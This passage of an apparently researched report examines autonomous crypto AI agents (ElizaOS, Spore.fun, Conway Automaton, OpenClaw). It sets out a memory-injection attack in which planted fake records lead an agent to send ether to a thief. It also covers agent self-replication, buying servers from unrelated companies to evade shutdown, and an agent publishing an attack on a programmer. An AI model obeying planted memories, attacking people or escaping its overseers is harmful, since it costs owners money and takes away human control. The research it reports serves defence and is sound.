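- wallet keys, and some money in the wallet

Trading on Solana requires a few more settings, including keys to two data services and a limit on how far the price may move before a trade goes through. The launcher doesn't have to write the loop, the memory system or the code that connects to X and the blockchains. The framework therefore makes an agent much easier to launch, but it doesn't provide money and may add to the upkeep. Hayes (2026), in *Modular Architecture and Solana Integration*, cites a technical assessment that found dropped features and weak migration paths between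 versions. An agent that nobody updates could therefore stop working when X or a blockchain changes its interface.

Gao and colleagues stress that every part of Eliza is a regular program "under the full control of its user". This is true in the sense that the launcher can read and change any line of the code, stop the program, and empty the wallet, and the agent has no protection against this.

But this control only matters when the launcher uses it. While an agent runs unattended, its actions depend on how the model responds to whatever text arrives, and anyone can send text to a public X account. The launcher can switch the agent off after a bad payment but can't reverse the payment, because blockchain transactions are final. A launcher who checks on the agent once a day could find that it has given away all its money. To control the money, the launcher would have to set up limits in advance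 that apply before each payment, such as a maximum amount or a list of approved recipients.

### Planting false memories

Patlan and colleagues, from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, tested how easily an outsider could get money out of an ElizaOS agent. They connected an agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then posted a reply asking it to send 0.001 ether to "my other account". The agent did so on Sepolia, a test network where the currency is worthless. When the researchers repeated the request on the main Ethereum network, the agent sent real money.

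As a simple defence against this, the researchers changed the prompt to mark text from outside as data and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it. The agent then refused the same request. But the defence stopped working if the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel, because that payment was in the agent's memory and a request for another one looked normal.

This suggested a stronger attack, in which the thief writes false entries into the agent's memory. On Discord, the researchers sent an agent a message containing a fabricated exchange, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, and then a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the entire message. Later, a user on X asked the same agent to transfer some ether, again on the test network. Because the agent used one memory for both platforms, the runtime retrieved the fabricated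 exchange along with the real history, and the agent sent the ether to the attacker's address. In another test, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into an agent's database, which a real thief could do only after breaking into the database.

To measure how often such attacks work, Patlan and colleagues built a set of simulated tasks, such as trading, staking and voting, and ran four closed models on them: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They compared malicious instructions in data that the agent looked up with the same instructions in its memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. Combining its results from the three groups of multi-step tasks gives these rates:

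| Instructions given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks through looked-up data that succeeded | Attacks through memory that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat marked text as data | 93% | 2% | 75% |
| Also watch for risky instructions | 93% | 1% | 51% |
| Also ask the user before any transaction | 75% | 1% | 40% |

So the model had learned to discount text from outside, but it still relied on what looked like its own history. Telling the model to ask the user helped most, but an autonomous agent is supposed to work without human approval. It also made the models less useful. GPT-4o completed 90% of the tasks with the basic instructions and only 19% when it had to ask, presumably because it often waited for a confirmation that never came.

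These rates overstate the risk in one respect, because the researchers put the false memories straight into the prompt. A real thief must first get the agent to save the memory, and the framework must then retrieve it at the right moment. The models are also old now, and within the study the more capable ones resisted both kinds of attack better. Newer models may therefore do better than those in the table, though we can't tell from the study by how much.

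Further training was the best defence they tried. The team trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 5,200 examples, of which 2,199 contained attacks through memory. On simpler, single-step tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from 85% to 1.7%, or two out of 121. The test used the same kind of attacks as the training, so a new kind might succeed more often. A public agent may also face many attempts. If a thief made a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is about 82%, though attempts on the same model, like hostile launches, aren't really independent.

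The argument that someone will always launch a hostile agent also suggests that someone will always attack agents. Anyone who can write to an agent can try to steal from it, and thieves have a financial incentive that the person behind ChaosGPT did not.

Patlan and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved addresses as one safeguard, but note that it is impractical for users who often deal with new addresses. The list would suit an agent that pays only for its server and its model, since those payments go to the same addresses every month. It would be much less suitable for an agent that trades widely, or for one that copies itself and gives each copy a new wallet, whose address wouldn't exist when the launcher wrote the list.

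Two months before the study, the ElizaOS developers had put much of the responsibility on the people who build agents. Gao and colleagues wrote that every action with money at stake needs careful validation, and that an agent's developers should attack it to find its weaknesses. One of their design principles was "Roughness is better", meaning that a simple, slightly incomplete solution is better than a comprehensive one that is hard to maintain. This is reasonable for a small software project, but it means a launcher who just installs the framework and adds money shouldn't expect the money to be safe.

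### What theft does to an agent's lifespan

An agent that loses its money runs until the next bill for the server or the model is due, then stops unless someone pays. The person who launched it can refill the wallet, delete the false memory and add a limit on payments. An agent on its own would have to detect the theft, but a false memory works because the agent can't tell it from a real one. The false memory also survives a restart because it is stored in a database.

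An attacker might also use the agent instead of stealing its money. Patlan and colleagues mention an earlier demonstration against Virtuals, a rival platform, in which attackers altered character files so that agents would promote fraudulent tokens. A hijacked agent may run longer than it otherwise would if the attacker finds it worth paying for, but it no longer serves its launcher's goal.

Self-replication protects a population of agents against the failure of individual machines, but it doesn't offer much protection from this kind of attack. Copies with the same framework, model and defences have the same weakness, so a message used to rob one will probably work on many of the others. If the copies share a database, a single false memory could reach them all. A copy that starts with its parent's memories also inherits any that a thief has planted.

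### The fund that an agent was supposed to run

The project first became well known as an investment fund. In October 2024, Walters launched ai16z on Daos.fun, a website where people pooled cryptocurrency in funds. The name was a joke about Andreessen's firm, a16z, and the fund's supposed manager was an agent called Marc AIndreessen. Andreessen mentioned the fund on X, and its market value rose to nearly $100 million before falling to about half that, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024). Walters planned for the agent to base its decisions on token holders' suggestions, giving more weight to people who held more tokens or had given good advice before.

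At the time, this was only a plan. Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported within days that people were making the trades for ai16z and the other supposedly AI-managed funds on the site. Protos also found that most of the fund's assets were in another token Walters had created. Unchained later described token holders and the agent working together on proposals and votes. It isn't clear which model ran Marc AIndreessen, but whoever held the fund's wallet keys could have overruled it.

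In January 2025, the ai16z project changed its name to ElizaOS at a16z's request, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS*. Later that year, holders exchanged their ai16z tokens for new ones. In April 2026, a group of holders sued Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others in a federal court in New York. They alleged that the defendants had sold ai16z as a fund run by an independent agent although insiders controlled it, and had diluted holders during the exchange. According to Hayes, the complaint states that the supply rose from 1.1 billion tokens to 11 billion.

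The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it and had handed over the rest of its funds. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that he also promised never to support another token linked to Eliza and said he would keep working on the software.

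The dispute was about how much a person influenced an agent's decisions, which outsiders had few ways to check. A public blockchain records which wallet made a payment, but not whether a model or a person chose to make it. The holders therefore had to trust Walters about the extent of human involvement, which mattered to what they were buying.

Agents that other people had built with ElizaOS didn't need the fund or its token. The code's open-source licence lets anyone copy and change it, so closing the foundation doesn't shut them down. They may still work less well if fewer people maintain the plugins. An automated project report listed 34 active contributors in February 2026 (ElizaOS, 2026), and Hayes found that development was continuing in July.

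### How many agents there are, and which models they use

There seems to be no public, independent count of how many ElizaOS agents people have launched or how many are still active in 2026. The project's own figures mostly measure other things. Gao and colleagues write that the projects using ElizaOS had a combined market value of over $20 billion on 1 January 2025. That figure reflects the price investors put on the projects, not the money their agents held. Patlan and colleagues repeat the project's claim that its bots managed over $25 million, about an eight-hundredth as much.

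Hayes's article attributes the figure of 150,000 agents to BNB Chain, a blockchain whose operators counted the agents deployed on their network by April 2026. A subheading in the article presents the figure as the number of ElizaOS agents, but the count isn't specific to ElizaOS. It also doesn't show how many of the agents were doing anything.

Counts of all crypto agents are hardly more reliable. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a company that sells services to blockchain developers, reported about 400 agents in January 2026 and more than 250,000 active daily across three blockchains in the first quarter. *250,000 Daily Active On-Chain AI Agents* (Noda, 2026), which the same company published nine days earlier, gave 50,000 daily active agents a year before. The figure of 400 and the daily figures probably count different things, because otherwise the number of agents would have fallen from 50,000 to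 400 during 2025 and then risen above 250,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

Counts differ even for a single registry. For March 2026, BlockEden.xyz reported 36,512 active agents on Ethereum under ERC-8004, a standard that gives agents a public listing. HOL's *State of AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 15 registries, listed 18,344 for the same standard and blockchain that month. A listing costs little and can remain after the agent stops running, so the number of agents that did any work could be far below either figure.

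Interest in the code is easier to measure. In May 2026, beam's *elizaOS/eliza*, a profile on a site that tracks software projects, listed about 18,000 stars, 682 contributors and 5,500 forks, which are copies of the code made on GitHub. The number of forks isn't a count of agents, because many developers fork a project to look at it or change a few lines, and one installation can run several agents without any fork. Thousands of people have probably at least tried ElizaOS, but we can't tell from these figures how many agents lasted longer than a week.

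There is no count of how many ElizaOS agents use open-weight models either. The framework works with OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models and with open ones such as Llama and Qwen, and Hayes notes that Llama can run on the launcher's own machine. The sample code in Gao and colleagues' paper selects Anthropic, but that isn't evidence of what launchers chose. Closed models may well be more common because they are easier to set up, requiring only a key and no graphics processor. A launcher who rents access to Llama instead of running it at home still depends on a hosting company, so the model's name in a character file isn't enough to tell who can stop the agent.

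## Spore.fun and Conway Automaton: agents launched to pay their own way and produce offspring

An ordinary ElizaOS agent doesn't copy itself, and when its money runs out, the person who launched it has to decide whether to add more. Two later projects tried to build agents that could reproduce and raise their own money. Spore.fun, which started in December 2024, ran agents that paid for their servers by issuing crypto tokens and created new agents when a token did well. Conway Automaton, released in February 2026, gives an agent a wallet, and the agent must find income before the balance reaches zero. Agents in both projects produced other agents without a person starting them by hand. But people supplied most of the money and all of the servers, and there is little evidence that agents can cover their costs by working.

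### The rules of Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala Network built Spore.fun. Phala rents out servers whose processors have sealed areas called trusted execution environments (TEEs). In his launch essay, *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (2024), Tong argued that AI designed only by people will share people's limits, so AI should create AI. He hoped for a million diverse agents and for artificial general intelligence to arrive sooner. He warned readers not to invest lightly.

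Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, describe the life of an agent on the platform:

1. The agent, an ElizaOS program, starts inside a TEE on Phala's servers and creates its own login for X there.
2. It issues a token on Pump.fun, the site where a stranger had launched GOAT, and posts memes and price news on X to attract buyers.
3. It pays rent to Phala out of its holdings.
4. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent creates a child.
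5. If the token doesn't get there within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down and its remaining money goes into a common pool.

The $500,000 is the value of all the tokens together, not money the agent has. It mostly measures how much attention a token is getting.

When a token passed the threshold, the agent's program created a wallet for the child, launched the child's token and copied the parent's template, a file of settings that the developers called a genome. The program made random changes to the copy, for example to how often the child would post, how its prompts were worded, or how much money it kept available for trading.

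Hu and Rong write that all the agents ran on the same language model, though they don't name it. Evolution on Spore.fun could therefore produce an agent with a better posting schedule but not a more capable model, which is a serious problem for Tong's plan to reach general intelligence this way. It is also unclear whether a model company could have stopped the agents. Hu and Rong report that the model ran inside Phala's TEEs, which would suggest open weights, because companies rarely hand their closed models to an outside host.

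### Thirteen offspring and one survivor

Hu and Rong followed the project for four months and saw every stage of the cycle. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth, for a total of 13 descendants. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its token had a total value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

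A population grows only while the average agent has more than one child. On Spore.fun, the original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, who averaged three each. The average then fell to two thirds in the third generation, a quarter in the fourth and zero in the fifth. According to Hu and Rong, the copying routine worked each time a token reached the $500,000 threshold. Reproduction was therefore limited by demand for the tokens. Adam and Eve had launched into a market that one developer called "so hot" that speculators bought both tokens almost at once. When people lost interest in memecoins, fewer tokens reached the threshold. Reaching it didn't guarantee survival either, since Adam and Eve had also stopped by May.

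Trading bots, which the developers called snipers, also caused trouble. They watched the public wallets that paid for new tokens. As soon as a parent launched a child's token, they bought up the cheap initial supply and left nothing for ordinary buyers. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out Generation 1. They presumably mean an early attempt at offspring, because the original agent survived.

The developers, rather than the agents, found a way around the snipers. They first made the parent spread its money over seven possible tokens and keep the one that snipers had touched least. Ordinary users complained because the other six would be abandoned. For the third generation, the developers wrote a phased launch in which the agent created candidate tokens, dropped any with suspicious early buying, and published the address only when the buying pattern looked normal. Phala advertises Spore.fun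 as evolution "without human intervention", but without these changes there might have been no third generation. Hu and Rong wonder whether the agents lived in the wild or in a "heavily curated, albeit dangerous, digital terrarium".

Adam and Eve had identical code, but within two weeks they responded differently to a developer's proposal to let people contribute settings to their children. Adam posted that he wanted no human-interaction features in his bloodline, while Eve welcomed help. Hu and Rong attribute the split to different memories and the randomness of the model's output, not to any intention. Tong then made the two positions into separate rules for Adam's and Eve's descendants. So a model's text influenced how the lineages would develop, but a person chose to act on it, much as Ayrey did for Truth Terminal. Trolls also exploited one agent's memory by repeating an insult until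 it filled the memory and the agent started using it.

The TEEs gave the agents less independence than the marketing implied. They could keep Phala's staff from reading an agent's keys, but they couldn't stop a machine's owner from switching it off. The developers also had a kill switch that could end any agent. X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day and required a verified phone number for accounts that used its programming interface. In April 2025, it introduced a policy that let it suspend accounts it considered inauthentic.

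Hu and Rong's evidence is limited. They collected 17,232 posts, all from the original agent, and more than nine in ten were replies. Their account of the developers' aims rests on two one-hour interviews, and Phala supplied some of the agent data. They wrongly state that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself, so they may sometimes credit an agent with something a person did. Their family tree is more reliable than their interpretation, because each token launch left a record on a public blockchain.

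### How an Automaton starts, pays and stops

On 17 February 2026, Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, announced what he called the first AI able to support itself, improve itself and make copies with no person involved, according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. Tong had made much the same claim for Spore.fun 14 months earlier. The main difference is that an Automaton doesn't have to issue a token and can try to earn money any way it finds, such as selling software, writing articles or trading.

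According to *Automaton*, Conway Research's documentation for the software, a launcher downloads the program and starts it with a few commands. The program generates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway's service, so no one has to give their own name to open the agent's account. The launcher then enters a name for the agent, a "genesis prompt" with its first instructions, and a creator address, which is the address of the launcher's own wallet.

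A new wallet is empty, so somebody has to fund it. The documentation includes a command the creator can use to do this, with $5 as the example amount. The agent then runs in the usual loop, except that each pass also gives the model its current balance. A second program, the heartbeat, checks the balance and the agent's health on a schedule, even when the main loop is asleep. The agent writes its own SOUL.md file and can edit its source code, although some files are off limits and the software logs every change for the creator.

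The agent pays for its server and for each use of a model in stablecoins, crypto tokens whose value follows the dollar. It can do so through x402, a standard that lets a program pay for something on the web without opening an account or asking a person to approve the payment. As the balance falls, the agent cuts its spending:

| Balance | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading model and checks in often |
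| Low | Switches to a cheaper model, checks in less often and drops tasks that can wait |
| Critical | Uses a model as little as possible while looking for any income |
| Zero | Stops |

An agent with money to spare can create a child. It starts a new virtual server, funds the child's wallet, writes the child's genesis prompt and lets it run, as the launcher did for the parent. The parent doesn't have to pass on its own instructions, so the child's work can be quite different. The two can exchange messages, but the child has to cover its own costs.

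*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes the same cycle in general terms. The agent reproduces once its savings exceed a replication budget. In one version, each copy keeps all its revenue, and the original developer neither controls the copy nor profits from it. This makes the copy more independent but removes one reason for the developer to help when something breaks.

The documentation lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5 as available models. The first three are closed, while Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight. Automatons reached all of them through Conway's service and ran on servers from Conway Cloud, its hosting business. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could have cut off Conway's access to its model, but the agents could then have switched to Kimi. Conway Research could have cut off both the servers and the models for every agent that relied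 on it. The person who launched an agent could stop it directly if it ran on a home computer, or let it run out of money if it ran on Conway Cloud and wasn't earning any.

Wen argues that AI can't act independently because it lacks permission, not intelligence. ChainCatcher quotes his complaint that agents built on OpenClaw can't buy servers or register domain names on their own. Conway deals with this by selling to agents without asking who is behind them, and its tools also work with OpenClaw and other frameworks. But Conway itself presumably needs ordinary accounts with its suppliers, so a company still goes through the identity checks, once on behalf of many agents.

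### Were there 18,000 agents?

Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment*, reported that Automaton had more than 18,000 registered agents within days of its release, but gave no source for the number. We can partly check it because, according to the documentation, each Automaton registers on the Base blockchain under ERC-8004, the public listing standard for agents.

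*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counted about 51,000 registrations on Base under that standard up to 13 May 2026, across all projects. Roughly 13,700 of them (26.9%) had a valid registration file. If 18,000 Automatons had registered there, they would have made up more than a third of all registrations, and at least 4,300 of them would have lacked a valid file. That is possible, but the 18,000 figure may instead have counted accounts with Conway's service.

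Either way, like other registry counts, the number doesn't show how many agents were working. Wen's own estimate was lower. *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (TBPN Digest, 2026) summarises an interview in which he said thousands of Automatons were checking GitHub for new versions of the code. This is better evidence that the programs were running, at least for a few days in February.

Wen was covering a good part of the agents' bills himself the week he announced an AI that earned its own existence. He also described loading server credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and reaching the limit on his personal credit cards.

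It's unclear whether Conway Cloud still operates as of October 2026. In February, *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) reported that nobody had verified whether it could provide computing at a meaningful scale.

### Whether agents earn their upkeep

There doesn't seem to be any count of how many Automatons earned more than they spent. Wen expected most to fail and a few to do very well, as with start-ups. He didn't name the successful strategies because, he said, an agent with a profitable trade has no reason to reveal it. That is a fair point about traders, but it leaves no way to check his claim that some strategies succeed.

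*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community under the name Tiphis, was supposedly written by an Automaton called Fortune Cat. It reports more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud and $7.61 left in credits. The agent normally used MiniMax M2.5, a cheap open-weight model. The post lists "revenue models that actually work", including articles that earn tips, and ends by asking for tips, but it gives no figure for earnings. It also reports 371 child agents, all of which had stopped. These were short-lived workers for single tasks, so they are little evidence of whether offspring can support themselves. Nobody has verified the post, and a person could have written it.

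Evidence from other projects is no more encouraging. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog post under the name samiopenlife, an agent reports a budget of $30 a day and a single paying customer, who bought a bot in the second week. The agent would have needed about 47 times as much income to break even. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a rather weak source, reports that the project behind this agent gave six agents $600 each and that five of them died. If both accounts are right, the remaining agent's $600 and its $50 of earnings covered only about a quarter of the $2,370 it spent, and somebody else paid the rest.

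mycel (2026), in *agent economy report*, found evidence of revenue for only two of at least 27 registered agents in another group. An agent apparently wrote this report too. It put one agent's income at $10 to $50 a month and the other's at $50 to $200. The higher earner was called daimon111. A week later, thoth (2026), in *Network Post-Mortem*, listed an agent named daimon, possibly the same one, as inactive since the day of mycel's report. According to thoth, agents in that network stopped because their operators stopped paying. build or die's *The Graveyard*, a page from a company that runs agents until their deposit is gone, lists 66 that have ended. Users had killed some of them before the money ran out.

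Even these small incomes might be enough for a cheap agent. An agent that spends $30 a day needs about $900 a month, far more than any of these agents seems to have earned. According to Fortune Cat's post, smaller models cut model costs by about 90%. If the same saving applied to the whole $30, the agent would need only $90 a month, which is within mycel's range for the better earner. But a cheaper model will often do worse work, so income may fall too. Agents will probably have the best chance of supporting themselves if models become cheaper but stay good enough that somebody will pay for their work.

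To replicate, an agent must earn more than it spends and save the difference until it can pay for a child. An agent that earns $1.50 a day, spends $1, and needs $20 to start a child can afford one every 40 days. If its income drops to $1.10, it takes 200 days, and at $1 or less it never saves enough. Small changes in income therefore greatly affect how fast a population grows, and copies that sell the same service to the same customers will lower each other's income.

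Figures for machine payments can't show whether agents make a profit, because each payment is income for one party and a cost for another. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments through 30 companies, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. The total could be that large even if every agent were losing money to the companies that sell it computing.

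Agents have made far more money from people speculating on their tokens than from work. People bought the original Spore.fun agent's token hoping the price would rise, and the agent's wallet held $114,000. That would cover an agent costing $30 a day for more than ten years, if it could sell its holdings at that value. The original agent could have supported its children for a long time, but Tong's rules required each child to attract its own buyers.

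### Buterin's objection and Wen's answer

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, criticised Automaton on 19 February 2026. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes the start of his post, which objects to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs". He meant that people should be close enough to an AI system to see what it does and correct it. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, he worries that agents will pursue the wrong objective for longer when nobody is checking. Buterin wrote that the result for now is "slop", content that solves no one's problems, but that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, the result could be irreversible and one that Wen himself would regret.

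Buterin also disputed that the agents were sovereign, because they relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies can switch the models off, people still have some control. An Automaton that ran entirely on open weights would be more sovereign and, on his own argument, more dangerous. This criticism and his main objection can both be true, but they imply that Wen should make opposite changes.

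Wen doesn't seem to have replied to Buterin directly. In the interview that TBPN Digest summarises, dated the same day, he defended the project on safety grounds. He acknowledged that agents could waste users' money or exploit online platforms, but argued that it was better to build them in the open, where a community can watch them, than to let them develop in private. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, argued similarly in comments that Nancy quotes. He thought attempts to stop people from building such agents were futile and that it made more sense to shape the platforms they run on.

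The other part of Wen's answer is a constitution that comes with the software and passes to every child. It has three laws, with earlier ones overriding later ones. First, an agent must never harm people, and if it is unsure whether an action is harmful, it must not act. Second, it must earn its living through honest work that others voluntarily pay for, and accept death rather than break the first law. Third, it must never deceive anyone, but it must also "owe nothing to strangers" and guard its strategy and prompt against manipulation. The creator has the right to inspect everything.

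These rules address the most obvious danger, that an agent short of money will turn to fraud. But they work only if the model follows them. The software stops an agent from editing the constitution, but because the code is open-source, a launcher can delete the constitution before starting the agent. The most dangerous launchers are the most likely to do that. A less malicious launcher might find the rules vague. The first law forbids financial harm, for instance, but TBPN Digest mentions prediction markets as a source of income, and one trader's gain there is usually another's loss.

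The third law also weakens Wen's argument for openness. Anyone can read Automaton's code, but strangers can't see what a particular agent is planning, and the agent has instructions not to tell them. That leaves oversight to the creator, who can look at the logs but doesn't have to approve anything and may have lost interest.

The need to earn money arguably gives Automaton agents some human feedback, since nobody pays for a useless agent. But a payment shows only that one customer was satisfied, not whether the agent harmed people who weren't part of the deal. On Spore.fun, buyers rewarded whichever agent attracted the most attention, and it is hard to see how their money corrected anything. COAI Research's *Position* links Automaton to gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could lose influence little by little as AI systems take over economic roles. Agents that lose money almost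 everywhere are not close to doing that, but Buterin's warning was mainly about what happens when they get better.

### Self-replication or automated launching?

People and agents divided the work in similar ways in the two projects:

| Task | Spore.fun | Conway Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules and the copying routine | Phala's developers | Wen and other programmers |
| Providing servers | Phala | Conway Research |
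| Providing money | People who bought tokens | Launchers and Wen at first, then any customers |
| Attracting income | The agent, by posting on X | The agent, by looking for work or trading |
| Deciding to copy | A fixed rule at $500,000 | The agent, if it can afford a child |
| Carrying out the copy | The agent's program | The agent's program |
| Fixing what breaks | Mostly the developers | The agent in part, and people who maintain the framework and servers |

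Producing offspring seems to count as self-replication in the broad sense in both projects, at least where each child had its own server. A child could keep running after its parent stopped, which meets Pan and colleagues' condition that the copy be separate. The parent copied only its settings and instructions, which are a small part of an agent. Neither project required an agent to copy a model's weights or break into a machine.

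A system doesn't need to be intelligent to produce offspring. In Tierra, an earlier experiment described in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), short hand-written programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time inside a single computer. Spore.fun's copying was nearly as mechanical, since a routine ran when a number passed a threshold, so it is little evidence of what its language model could do. Automaton leaves more to the model, which has to decide whether a child is worth the money and what the child should do. But to create the child, the model calls a tool that people wrote for that purpose, on a service that people built to accept the request.

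Both projects are better described as automated launching, though they meet a broad definition of self-replication. There is no good evidence that either met Kinniment and colleagues' stricter definition, which includes earning money and recovering from failure. Spore.fun's agents needed their developers to deal with the snipers, and no Automaton is known to have paid for a surviving child from its own earnings.

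The distinction matters most for shutting the agents down. All 14 agents in Spore.fun's family tree depended on Phala's servers, so Phala could have stopped the original and every descendant without looking for them. Conway Research could have done the same to the agents on its cloud. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* describes EternalSeedBox, a system of file-sharing servers that use bitcoin to buy new servers from an outside marketplace, so its designers can't end it just by closing their own hosting business. A launcher could change Automaton's open-source code so that its agents also buy servers from outside, using several unrelated companies. Each company would then have to find and stop the agents on its own machines, though the agents would still need enough money to pay every company.

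## OpenClaw: ordinary users launch agents in large numbers

Spore.fun and Automaton attracted people who wanted to see whether an agent could support itself. OpenClaw, which became popular in late January 2026, attracted far more people, many of whom wanted an assistant that could read their email and run errands online. They provided the computer, the accounts and the money, and some then barely monitored what the agent did. One of these agents published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, though its owner says they never asked for the attack.

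### How an OpenClaw agent keeps going

OpenClaw runs in the background on a home computer or a rented server and connects a language model to the owner's chat apps, such as WhatsApp or Telegram. As with ElizaOS, the owner chooses the model and can change it later.

The model remembers nothing from one session to the next, so the agent's identity and memory have to come from text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a page of the project's documentation, lists the main ones:

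| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and limits on behaviour |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and emoji |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use the memory files |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences and current projects |
| MEMORY.md | Facts and decisions worth keeping for a long time |
| Daily logs | Notes on what happened, with one file per day |

An OpenClaw agent can rewrite its standard startup files while it runs. By default, OpenClaw puts at most 60,000 characters of them into the model's prompt, which is about 60 kilobytes of English text. This is consistent with the estimate in *Personality Self-Replicators* that about 50 kilobytes make one agent different from another.

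In the first months of 2026, an OpenClaw agent had a "heartbeat", which prompted the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. Each time, OpenClaw instructed the model to read and follow a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needed attention, the model replied with a fixed code, which OpenClaw discarded. Later in the year, the developers replaced the heartbeat with an ordinary scheduled job, which OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* calls a "Proactive check". It also runs every 30 minutes unless the owner or the model provider sets a different interval.

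Keeping an agent running costs money because model companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. According to the documentation, a heartbeat that includes the full conversation history can use around 100,000 tokens, so 48 heartbeats a day would use about 4.8 million. Starting each one in a fresh session cuts this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per heartbeat, or at most 240,000 a day.

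The agent's abilities depend on the tools and accounts its owner gives it. It can run commands, use a web browser, and send email from any account it can log in to. Its tools can reach files on the computer outside the workspace folder unless the owner turns on a separate sandbox.

Some agents also do part of their own maintenance. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from a research group at Northeastern University, describes agents whose browser stopped working after their server restarted. The agents found the missing software, installed it, and wrote a script to prevent the same fault. When their email connection crashed, they logged in again without being asked. These are the group's own anecdotes, with no count of the faults the agents failed to fix. The agents were also still running after each fault, so the anecdotes don't show that an agent could recover from a closed account or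 an unpaid server bill.

The group's agents ran on servers rented from the hosting company Fly.io, which could have shut them down. Two used Anthropic's closed Claude models, so Anthropic could have stopped those as well. Two others used Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that Automaton also offered. One agent, Flux, got its initial setup through a conversation with another agent, Ash, which is a small step towards agents launching agents. Another agent, Mira, emailed everyone in the laboratory before anyone told it to stop.

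### Downloads, exposed installations and active agents

OpenClaw clearly spread fast, but the available figures measure different things. *Personality Self-Replicators* counted 51,000 copies of the code on GitHub in March and called OpenClaw the site's most popular software project. By September it had about 389,000 stars, compared with 243,000 for a rival framework, Hermes Agent, according to ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026). ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reports 4.7 million downloads in a single week. Both articles are machine-written summaries of other people's posts, so their figures call for some caution. The second headline also equates downloads with people, but download counts usually include updates and automatic installations, and one person can account for dozens.

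Security companies have counted installations by scanning the internet for OpenClaw's control page. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 on 31 January 2026. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard's count had passed 135,000 by 12 February. Lower counts had appeared earlier that day, so much of the jump probably came from a more complete scan rather than a rush of new users.

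These scans miss the more careful owners, because a scanner can find OpenClaw only if its owner has opened it to the internet. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The number of installations in February was therefore higher than the number exposed, perhaps much higher. However, the scans can also count agents that have done nothing for weeks, because their control pages stay online.

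Nobody seems to have counted active OpenClaw agents. The scans suggest that at least tens of thousands of installations were running in early February, but they don't show how many of the agents acted without a prompt from their owners. There is also no good count of how many used each model.

### Moltbook: 1.5 million accounts, 17,000 owners

Moltbook seemed like it might provide the missing count. It was a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, vote and comment, while people watched. It went viral within days of its launch in late January and soon had 1.5 million registered agents.

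The security company Wiz examined the site on 31 January and found that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* confirms the widely reported figures of about 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner.

Probably few people ran 88 agents, though. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register accounts, so a short program could create a million. If one person had done that, the other owners would have had about 29 accounts each on average, and a few similar programs would bring the typical owner down to one or two. An account also didn't need an agent, because Moltbook couldn't check whether a post came from a model. A person could post as an "agent" by sending a simple web request.

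So the figure of 17,000 owners is more reliable as a count of people than the 1.5 million accounts are as a count of agents. The owner count is still uncertain, because joining required only an unverified X account and one person can have several.

It is harder to tell who wrote the posts. Wiz showed that people could easily pose as agents and that there were far fewer people than accounts, but it didn't measure how many posts people had written. It concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which Fortune (2026) repeated as a finding that could damage the site's reputation. But a person who operates a bot may write every post, suggest a topic, or do nothing after the first day.

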